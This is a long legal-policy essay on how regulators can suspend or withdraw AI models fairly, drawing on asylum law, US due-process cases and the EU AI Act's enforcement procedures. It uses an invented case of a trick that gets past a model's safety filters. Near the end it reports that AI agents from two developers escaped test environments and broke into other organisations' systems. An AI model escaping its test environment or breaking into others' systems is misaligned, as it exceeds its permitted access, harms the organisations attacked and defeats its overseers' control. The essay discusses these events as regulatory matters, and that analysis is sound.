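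An adjudicator who is not a lawyer may assess a journalist's story as well as a judge would. It matters more who can appoint, promote and dismiss the adjudicators, because the American judges lost their jobs despite their title.

### What an AI regulator could copy

An AI regulator could copy the separate evidence unit. In the invented case of the AI model with weak filters, the government's testing office could keep a public record of how attackers use AI, which tricks defeat common filters and how much help other models give. The deputy minister and the tribunal would both use this record, and the company could see the sources and dispute them. Some evidence about attacks would have to stay secret, though, so the company might see only a summary of it. The office would still have to test the particular model, much as an asylum official has to interview the journalist. *Alace* suggests a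 further safeguard, letting the tribunal consult evidence that the office left out.

Review on current facts also suits AI models. Suppose the deputy minister withdraws the model in March, when the trick works on 60 of 200 requests, and the company repairs the filter in April. At a hearing in May, the trick works on only 2. A court that asks only whether the order was reasonable in March might uphold it, even though the reason for it has largely disappeared. A tribunal that uses current facts could lift the order without finding that the deputy minister made a mistake. But if researchers had found a worse trick in April, she could use that evidence too, and the company would need time to answer it.

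This kind of review would work badly for fines. A repair in April does not change what the company knew in March, so a tribunal reviewing a penalty should look at the facts as they were then. This kind of review could also tempt a regulator to issue an order on weak evidence and look for better evidence before the hearing. Requiring the original order to state its reasons would discourage this, especially if the company could recover its losses when those reasons were poor.

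Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could compare hundreds of officials because there were so many asylum cases. The same comparison would be harder for AI models, because a country might issue only a few orders against them each year. A regulator could instead give the same test results to two panels that don't talk to each other. If the panels often reached opposite conclusions, decisions would depend too much on who was judging.

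### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Asylum law sets a low standard of proof because sending someone back to persecution is worse than protecting someone who didn't need it. Suppose it is nine times as bad. If *p* is the probability of persecution, the state should grant protection when 9 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10%. More generally, if failing to act against a real danger is *r* times as bad as acting needlessly, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 / (1 + *r*).

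The same formula applies to withdrawing an AI model. If leaving a dangerous model on the market is nine times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, the regulator should act once the probability of danger is above 10%. But in asylum a 10% threshold protects an individual from the government, while here it helps the government restrict a company in order to protect the public. A rule that uncertainty should always favour the weaker party, or the person who challenges the state, would not account for this difference.

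The ratio won't always favour the regulator. For a model that only writes better phishing emails, a needless withdrawal might be four times as bad as leaving the model available, if hospitals and security teams depend on it. Then *r* is one quarter and the threshold rises to 80%. The automatic right to stay during an asylum appeal is also a poor guide to whether an AI order should be suspended during review. Refugees usually have that right because deportation could do irreversible harm, but suspending an order against an AI model may itself do irreversible harm.

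Asylum and AI cases also differ in who has the evidence. A refugee can rarely get documents from the people who tortured her, so it would be unfair to refuse her for lacking them. An AI developer has the model, the usage logs and the engineers who built the filters. This is a good reason to make the company hand over information, but a weaker one to make it prove that the model is safe, because no developer can show that nobody will ever find a new way around the filters. A legislature could require the company to provide the evidence and still require the ministry to show that the risk is above the threshold.

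## How can an order take effect at once and still be tested?

Most people who appeal against an asylum refusal can stay in the country until a court rules, but a regulator who believes that attackers are already using a weakness in an AI model may not be able to wait for a ruling. For more than a century, US courts have let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards, under conditions developed in cases about frozen poultry, disability benefits, a racehorse and a small-town bank.

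### Forty-seven barrels of poultry

In October 1906, Chicago's food inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food without a hearing. When the company refused to hand over the barrels, the inspectors stopped all its business, which had been bringing in about $20,000 worth of goods a day.

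In the U.S. Supreme Court case *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in the freezer. It added that once the city had destroyed the barrels, nobody could prove the meat had been good.

The Court sided with the city. It reasoned that someone would have to guard the barrels until a hearing, and the guard might fail, so the legislature could decide that the danger justified seizing the food before a hearing. But the inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, who could sue them afterwards, and they would then have to convince a jury that the poultry had been unfit to eat. The Court also remarked that stopping the whole business "would seem to have been arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had chosen not to pursue that point.

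A hosted AI model remains available as evidence after it is withdrawn, so a tribunal can still have it tested. But a lawsuit afterwards gives less protection than it did in 1908, because US officials now have broad immunity from personal claims for damages. A developer therefore depends much more on a prompt hearing about the order itself.

### The *Mathews* test

US courts now use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much of a hearing must come before the government acts. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons, invited a reply and then stopped his benefits. He could have a full hearing afterwards, but people in his position waited more than a year for the result. He sued to get the hearing first.

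The Court weighed three things:

1. How much the private interest matters to the person who may lose it.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to take it away by mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. What the government needs, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, partly because he would get all his back payments if he won later and because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty. The decision to stop his benefits rested mostly on doctors' written reports, which he could see and answer in writing, so the Court expected a hearing to add little. The parties quoted reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. The Court gave these figures limited weight because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't necessarily show that the first decision had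 been wrong.

Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and that the family, having also lost their furniture, had to sleep in one bed. Back payments would not make up for that. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the test concentrates on technique and neglects the values due process protects. A developer might say, for instance, that it deserves an answer from the government even if the answer would rarely change the outcome.

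### Fifteen days and ninety days

On 22 June 1976 a harness racehorse called Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York. A urine test then found a drug in the horse. Its trainer, John Barchi, said he knew nothing about it, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The state suspended his licence for 15 days from 10 July under a rule that presumed a trainer was at least negligent if his horse had drugs in its system.

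In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi, a horse trainer, before a full hearing. The state needed only probable cause, and the word of its testing expert was enough at that stage, even though nobody had cross-examined him. But the full hearing had to follow "without appreciable delay". New York had set no deadline for the hearing, allowed another 30 days for a decision and barred any stay in the meantime. Barchi could easily have served his whole suspension before the state had to prove anything, so the Court found the suspension unconstitutional. A concurring opinion added that even a short suspension can do lasting damage to a trainer's livelihood.

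Nine years later the Court accepted a much longer wait. A grand jury had indicted the president of a bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks. The FDIC suspended him without first holding a hearing. The law gave it 30 days from his request to hold one and another 60 days to decide.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this timetable in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). It considered the harm of delay to the banker, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake. It gave particular weight to the last factor because an independent grand jury had already found probable cause. It also thought a suspended banker had an interest in a careful decision, since an agency in a hurry might simply leave the suspension in place.

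So the 90-day period was upheld and the 15-day period was not, mainly because the banker had a guaranteed date for his answer and someone outside the FDIC had already looked at the evidence. By the same reasoning, separating assessment from decision could help an AI regulator defend its order. If a testing office that doesn't answer to the deputy minister confirms that the trick works, a court has more reason to let her order stand while the tribunal prepares. If she relies on her own staff, the tribunal should probably meet sooner.

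### Suspending a hosted model

Suppose the deputy minister in the invented case wants to suspend the model today. Under *Mathews*, the company's interest is commercial, and a large developer won't face personal hardship, such as losing a home, while it waits. But unlike Eldridge, who would have received back payments from the government if he had won, the company won't be compensated for the lost weeks. Its customers may suffer more than it does, for example if a hospital has built its appointment system on the model.

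The risk of a mistake depends on what the two sides dispute. Engineers can use test logs to settle, mostly in writing, whether the trick works on 60 of 200 requests, much as doctors could in Eldridge's case. Whether an amateur could do real damage with the answers is harder to settle, and the tribunal may want to question experts about it. A short written exchange before the order would still catch the simplest errors. For example, the company might show that the engineers had tested an old version, or that it had repaired the filter that morning.

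A rough calculation shows when two days' notice is worthwhile. Suppose the order has a 20% chance of being a mistake, and the company's reply would expose half of such mistakes. Suppose the order would also last 60 days before the tribunal ruled, and would cost the company and its customers $5 million a day. Notice then has a 10% chance of saving $300 million, which is worth $30 million on average. But there is an 80% chance that the danger is real, and the public would then face it for two more days. Notice is therefore worthwhile only if a real danger does less than about $19 million of damage a day.

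A trick that improves phishing emails may well do less damage than that, but one that lets attackers into hospital networks may do far more, and then the government's interest should prevail. A court that let New York suspend a trainer to protect the honesty of horse racing would probably accept an immediate order in such a case. The deputy minister could also cap requests during the two days, which would reduce the damage and leave time for the reply.

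The ministry can give notice more safely when it suspends a hosted model than in some other cases, because the company can do little to escape the suspension. A developer warned of a ban on publishing a model's weights, however, could publish them before the ban took effect, so the ministry would have a strong reason to give no warning.

### Writing the order

*Mathews* sets a minimum, and a legislature can add protections. The simplest is an expiry date. The order lapses unless someone confirms it, so a slow ministry loses its order instead of leaving the company to bear the delay. The date must leave enough time for serious tests, or the ministry will confirm the order on weak evidence. It also matters who confirms the order, because a deputy minister who can renew her own order every 30 days has something close to a permanent one.

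However, expiry can't replace review, because a 15-day order may run out before any tribunal meets, and the ministry may then argue that nothing is left to decide. A legislature could prevent this by letting the tribunal rule on expired orders, especially when the ministry has issued several in a row.

The standard of proof can rise as the order continues. At first the ministry might need only reasonable grounds, because it has had little time to investigate. After two months it has had time to repeat its tests, so the tribunal can expect stronger evidence. A rising standard is compatible with the low thresholds in asylum law, because the standard concerns how strong the evidence must be and the threshold concerns how likely the harm must be. If the public should tolerate no more than a 10% chance of serious harm, the ministry has to show that the chance is above 10%, not that harm is more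 likely than not. It has to show this first on reasonable grounds and later on the balance of the evidence.

A timetable for the invented case could combine expiry with a rising standard. Its early ruling and 60-day limit come from emergency orders in aviation.

| Day | What happens | What the ministry must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect | Reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is intolerable |
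| 7 | The tribunal decides whether to grant a stay | Serious harm is likely before day 60 without the order |
| 60 | The order expires unless the tribunal confirms it | The risk is more likely than not above the tolerable level |

In this table, the ministry bears the burden of proof throughout. Chicago's inspectors would have had the same burden in a lawsuit over the poultry. Under the banking law in *Mallen*, the suspended banker instead had to show that he was no threat to depositors. Congress had some reason for this, as he already faced a criminal charge, but a developer who receives a withdrawal order may have done nothing wrong. New York's presumption against trainers suggests a compromise. If the trick works in the ministry's tests, the tribunal could presume that it works for attackers too, unless the company can show otherwise from its usage logs.

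Whether to allow a stay is a harder choice. New York barred stays for harness trainers but not for thoroughbred trainers, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the difference because the legislature could regard harness racing as needing stricter control. A similar ban would prevent a tribunal that did not yet understand the evidence from putting a dangerous model back on the market, but it would also make the deputy minister's first decision stand until the review ended. A conditional stay partly avoids both problems. The tribunal could let the model return for customers whose identity the company has checked, provided the testing office sees the logs every day.

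A regulator has good reason to start with a milder restriction, such as a cap on requests or an extra filter. The Court in the poultry case similarly distinguished the bad barrels from the rest of the warehouse. But the restriction has to work soon. An order could require the company to apply a cap today, with a full suspension to follow in three days if the trick still gives attackers usable code.

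The order should also state the conditions for lifting it. If the deputy minister merely demands a "safe" model, the company can't know what to repair and the tribunal can't tell whether it has done so. Requiring that the trick fail on 200 fresh requests would be a clear condition, but not a sufficient one. Even if all 200 attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 requests would succeed about 15 times. The company might also block this trick but not a close variant. The conditions should therefore cover variants the company has not seen, and require monitoring that would catch someone who tries a thousand times.

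### Evidence the company may not see

The ministry may know from its intelligence service that attackers are using the trick, but refuse to reveal how it knows. The leading US case on this problem involves Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners that bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that examines foreign purchases for security risks, restricted Ralls's access to the sites. The President then ordered Ralls to sell.

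In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the President had taken Ralls's property without due process. According to the National Law Review, the court required the government at least to tell a company about the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court also rejected the argument that Ralls had given up these rights by buying without first asking the committee for approval.

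The ruling leaves the government a lot of discretion. As Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination* explains, the company should get this chance before the President's order, but courts can't review his final judgment about national security. The government may also withhold classified evidence. If the unclassified evidence is only a statement that "attackers may exploit the model", the company has little to rebut. JD Supra points out that Ralls had a property interest because it already owned the wind farms, whereas most buyers notify CFIUS before they complete a purchase. By analogy, a developer with a model on sale would have a stronger claim than one still waiting for permission to launch.

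European judges look more closely at the evidence. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a United Nations committee had linked to Osama bin Laden. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that a first freeze must come without warning, since the owner could otherwise move the money. But in 2008 it annulled Kadi's freeze because nobody had told him the reasons for it. The Commission then sent him a short summary of the reasons and kept the freeze.

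In *Kadi II* (2013) the Court of Justice ruled that judges must check whether at least one reason sufficient to support the decision has a solid factual basis. The authority has to prove its reasons. Judges can examine secret evidence themselves. If they find that the secrecy is unjustified and the authority still won't disclose the evidence, they must decide without it. If the secrecy is justified, they can order a summary, and may give the evidence less weight because the person could not answer it fully. The EU had produced nothing to support its allegations against Kadi, so he won. By then the United Nations had already taken him off its list, eleven years after the freeze began.

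Britain adds a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person. The advocate can test whether the ministry needs the secrecy and whether its evidence is consistent. But after seeing the file, the advocate can't discuss the case with that person without permission, and so can't ask whether there is an innocent explanation. Advocates also find it hard to call their own expert witnesses. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that an advocate does not make a detention hearing fair if the open allegations are too vague to answer and the secret evidence is decisive.

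These weaknesses would be serious in a dispute about an AI model. Suppose the secret file contains logs of an attack that seem to show the model writing malicious code. The company's engineers might see at once that the format belongs to a competitor's model, but a lawyer probably would not. A special advocate would need help from an engineer with security clearance, preferably one who knows this model.

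But a ministry that wants the weakness repaired must tell the company what the trick is. What it still keeps secret will mostly be who used the trick, against whom, and how the government found out. A summary such as "two groups used the trick in March, and one got into a hospital" might give the company enough to search its own logs and reply. If the ministry can't disclose even that much, the tribunal should at least see the evidence and be free to give it little weight, as in *Kadi II*.

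### Speed and fairness in a licensing law

Some proposals would require a government licence before a developer trains or releases a frontier model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US courts would treat such a law. The paper favours strong controls, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The paper concludes that a licensing law could survive if Congress clearly authorised it.

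In the paper's summary, Mark and Scher call due-process concerns "negligible", which is stronger than their analysis supports. They later write that a developer may be entitled to a hearing before losing a licence, except when the danger is imminent. They rely on a case in which Georgia suspended uninsured drivers' licences after accidents without first asking whether the drivers might be at fault. They also suggest that licences should lapse unless renewed, so that no developer acquires a right to keep one indefinitely.

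Mark and Scher worry more about delay in writing the rules. An agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments for 30 to 60 days and answer them. A White House office may review an important rule for up to 90 days before publication and another 90 afterwards. Getting permission to collect information from developers can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI agency from all these requirements, because a rule about dangerous capabilities could be out of date before it took effect.

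They ask for more care if the law restricts speech. They doubt that a model's weights count as speech, since people don't use them to express ideas to each other, but they expect courts to protect much of what users write with a model. A licensing system might then need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts would not require these safeguards if they found that the safety tests were neutral about content. If they found that the tests restricted particular content, the government would have to show that the rules were narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

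The exemptions and the safeguards don't conflict because the exemptions apply when the agency writes general rules and the safeguards apply when it refuses a particular model. But the standards for refusing a model come from those general rules. Without outside comments, the agency is more likely to overlook a bad definition of "dangerous capability", and developers will discover the mistake only when the agency refuses them a licence. With very little loss of speed, the agency could instead put a rule into force immediately, take comments afterwards and let the rule expire unless it answers them.

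The burden of proof is harder to reconcile. Mark and Scher want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before release, but they say the government must justify a refusal where speech is involved. As with a withdrawal order, a law could require the developer to supply the evidence and the agency to show that the risk is too high. It could also let the agency reject an incomplete application. This would be easier to defend in court, but it would allow the release of some models that nobody had shown to be safe, which a licensing system is supposed to prevent.

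## Who assesses, decides and reviews under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission of an advanced model and assess and reduce its risks. The developer can then release the model without permission, unlike under the licensing system that Mark and Scher propose for frontier models in the United States. The authorities can take the model off the market afterwards.

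The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. National authorities supervise most systems, while the Commission supervises all general-purpose models. In both cases the body that investigates also decides, unlike in EU food law, where EFSA assesses a risk and other bodies decide how to respond.

### AI systems: the national procedure

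Each member state has a market surveillance authority, which checks products that are already on sale. Its procedure for dangerous AI systems is in Articles 79 to 83, which are in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act:

1. The authority has reason to believe that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, so it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
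2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does too little, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The others have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable measures in their own markets.
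5. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and the company. It must rule within six months of the notification. Every member state must follow a ruling that upholds the measure, and the first country must lift its measure if the Commission rejects it.

For practices that the Act prohibits, the three-month limit is 30 days and the six-month limit is 60 days. Suppose Spain's authority finds in January that an app produces fake nude pictures of real people, and the company ignores the authority's order. If Spain bans the app at the start of February, the ban stays in force there while the other countries have until early March to object and the Commission has until early April to settle any dispute.

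The same authority therefore assesses the system and decides what to do about it. The definition of a risky product, which comes from general EU product law, covers only risks beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable", so officials have to judge how much risk is tolerable even while assessing the product.

The authority can demand the documentation and training data of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and other methods have failed. If the system runs on another company's model, the authority can ask the Commission for information about the model and should get it within 30 days. The Act also provides for EU testing centres that can advise authorities that have too few engineers.

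Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. The authority can order the company to remove the danger, and the Commission then decides, with no fixed deadline, whether the order was justified. Article 80 covers companies that wrongly classify a system as low-risk, and Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as a safety mark or registration.

The Commission's ruling on a disputed ban is a kind of independent review, because the Commission neither made the first decision nor answers to the authority that did. But the company cannot start this review. Another government or the Commission has to object to the ban, and that may not happen when the company is small and has customers in only one country. If nobody objects within three months, one authority's finding can become a reason for restrictions across the EU, even if no other authority has tested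 the system.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Articles 79 to 83 unchanged but postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until then, national authorities will mostly use the procedure against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as a chatbot that poses as a person.

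The Omnibus also moved supervision of many of the best-known products from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems from a model's own developer, including those for critical infrastructure, those that police forces provide and those for use in the administration of justice. In the invented case, the AI Office would supervise the company's own chatbot, and a national authority would supervise a hospital appointment system that another firm had built on the same model.

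The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over these systems, including inspections and orders to withdraw or recall them. Before it formally finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, and the office can make them binding instead of ruling against the company.

A national authority that suspects a problem with such a chatbot can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The office must notify the authorities in the countries where it plans to ban or restrict a system, but they cannot block the decision. Under the Omnibus, the company therefore deals with a single regulator, but the objection procedure that could have sent a national ban to a second decision-maker no longer applies.

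### General-purpose models: from alert to withdrawal

Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission exclusive power over the developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office carries out most of the work. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines the office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and every reference to it in the Act means the Commission.

The office can open an inquiry on its own initiative or at a national authority's request. Firms that build products on a model can also complain, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A scientific panel of outside experts can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the class of advanced models with stricter duties. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission may then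 use its powers but does not have to.

The Commission can begin by demanding documents. The AI Office can test the model if those documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. The office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

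The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows testers very deep access, which can include the weights, the computers that run the model and everything the developer's own staff can see. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which should make it harder for the developer to adapt a model to the tests.

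Article 93 then lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is called a request, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If, during talks, the developer of an advanced model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. In the invented case, the company would probably offer a repaired filter and identity checks.

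The text of Article 93 sets a stricter condition for reducing a risk than for withdrawing a model, which is a little odd. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal, the measure need only be necessary and appropriate, and the article does not expressly require the Commission to test the model first. EU courts would still expect the Commission to show that a milder measure would not be enough, which would be hard without tests.

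### How independent are the panel and the AI Office?

The panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). They must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and must not take instructions from anyone. But the Commission selects them for renewable two-year terms and can ignore their alerts. If the Commission does nothing, there is no order for a court to review, so the panel's independence protects better against needless investigations than against the Commission's failure to investigate.

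The Commission must also check the independence of the experts it appoints to test a model. It looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, at earlier work for the Commission, and at contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert in writing. Most of these rules protect the tests from developers' influence. They do less to limit the Commission's influence, since it chooses the experts and receives their report. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly, so the same person might help raise an alert and then test whether it was justified.

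The AI Office's staff work for the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and handles the EU's trade relations. As in the BSE crisis, such interests could affect how the Commission treats the evidence. It could face pressure to go easy on a large American developer during a trade dispute, or to be hard on one that competes with European firms.

A practical argument for keeping everything in one office is that few people can test a frontier model. The Act's preamble justifies central enforcement by the need to make the best use of EU expertise. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office short of engineers would struggle to set up a second team to check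 the first team's findings, but it could more easily publish those findings before the Commission decides.

### The developer's right to answer

Article 94 gives model developers the same basic rights that EU product law gives any manufacturer. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. If the case is urgent, it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly reconsider the measure.

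Developers have more rights when the Commission is considering a fine. They get its preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, and access to the file. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full documents, while the company's own staff get versions with other people's secrets removed. The lawyers would therefore have technical help that British special advocates often lack. But developers can't see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so they may not learn how the panel reached its advice.

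These additional rights apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings for a fine, and it can request a withdrawal before then. The company could therefore lose its market with fewer procedural protections than it would have before being fined. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still entitles it to be heard and to see its file, but a court might have to work out the details.

The Commission can act even faster under Article 5(3) of its procedural rules, which lets it order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence so far points to an infringement. The rule sets no expiry date for these measures. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the Commission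 a similar power but requires it to set a time limit for each order.

A developer might also question whether the Commission had the power to make this rule. The Act authorised it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that it can already request a withdrawal under Article 93, and that the new rule only sets out how to do so in an emergency.

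### Going to court

| | Most AI systems | Systems from the model's own developer | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | National authority | AI Office | AI Office or appointed experts |
| Who decides | The same authority | AI Office | The Commission |
| Who can overrule the decision before a court does | The Commission | Nobody outside the Commission | Nobody outside the Commission |
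| Which court reviews it | National courts | EU courts | EU courts |

A company challenges a national order in the courts of the country that issued it, under that country's procedure. German administrative courts, for example, investigate the facts themselves. A challenge there generally suspends the order automatically, unless a statute rules this out or the authority requires immediate enforcement, in which case the company can ask the court for a stay. In France the order stays in force unless a judge finds both urgency and serious doubt about its legality. EU law allows these differences but requires national courts to be able to grant interim relief to protect rights under EU law.

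National judges cannot annul a Commission decision. A judge who doubts a Commission ruling that a national ban is justified must refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

A developer that wants to contest a Commission decision directly normally has two months to sue in the General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They can also annul an unlawful withdrawal decision, but cannot replace it with a milder restriction. British tribunals likewise have more power over the FCA's fines than over its restrictions on firms.

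In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic assessments, but required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that nothing important is missing, and that it supports the conclusions. If the General Court applied this standard to AI, it could annul a withdrawal based on tests of an old version of a model. Such review may satisfy the European Court of Human Rights' "full jurisdiction" test when the parties disagree about how much risk is tolerable, but this is less clear when the company disputes a simple factual finding.

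The Commission's decision remains in force while the developer challenges it in court, unless the president of the General Court suspends it. The developer must apply for suspension separately and show that its case has reasonable substance, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interest in suspension outweighs the public interest in the decision. The president can suspend the decision briefly even before hearing the Commission. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, because a court could award compensation later.

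Large technology companies have found these conditions hard to meet. In 2004 the court's president refused to suspend orders that required Microsoft to share technical information with competitors and sell a version of Windows without its media player, because Microsoft had not shown irreparable harm. In 2023 Amazon won a suspension of its duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon might suffer irreparable harm but gave more weight to the public interest, because a delay of several years could let a harmful online environment persist.

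A developer would therefore probably fail to get a stay if there were credible evidence of danger, as Pfizer did with its antibiotic. The General Court often takes more than a year to decide a case.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European authorities had already used other laws against AI products. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over sexualised images from its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had gone further and blocked two chatbots.

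On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. It did not hear OpenAI before issuing the order. OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT from Italy within about a day. On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of one's data, and restored access on 28 April.

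The Garante had assessed the product, made the decision and judged whether OpenAI had done enough to fix the problem. The block kept OpenAI out of the Italian market for four weeks, and the two sides negotiated an end to it before any court could rule on it. Even a complete victory in court could not have restored that lost time. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, about three years after the original order.

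The Chinese developer DeepSeek responded differently. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked it what data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. The app had by then disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could reportedly still reach the website. Enforcing an order against a company with no staff or property in the EU depends heavily on app stores and network operators.

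Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act alone against ChatGPT in 2023 because OpenAI had no European headquarters. Data protection law normally gives the lead to the authority in the EU country where a company is based, which for OpenAI is now Ireland. Other authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months. Under the amended AI Act, an Italian authority with concerns about ChatGPT's safety would have to ask the AI Office to act. The Garante keeps its powers over personal data, so the two laws could lead to different orders against the same chatbot.

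### The first uses of the Commission's powers

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes informal talks on compliance as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a step for when talks are not enough.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information before the end of that month. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

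The first serious test may concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Both disclosed in July that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. The AI Office sent questions to the two companies on the panel's advice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

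The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only requested information and is assessing the replies. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

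Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission could also argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

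The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that probably doesn't help the Commission. The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to break into other companies. The case for enforcement looks stronger if the agents ran on models that were already on sale. The scope of the exemption is a question of law, which EU judges would decide without deferring to the Commission. If they read the exemption broadly, the Commission could not use the Act to restrict an unreleased model, even one that had already attacked a European company.

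## Who decided to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and on whose assessment?

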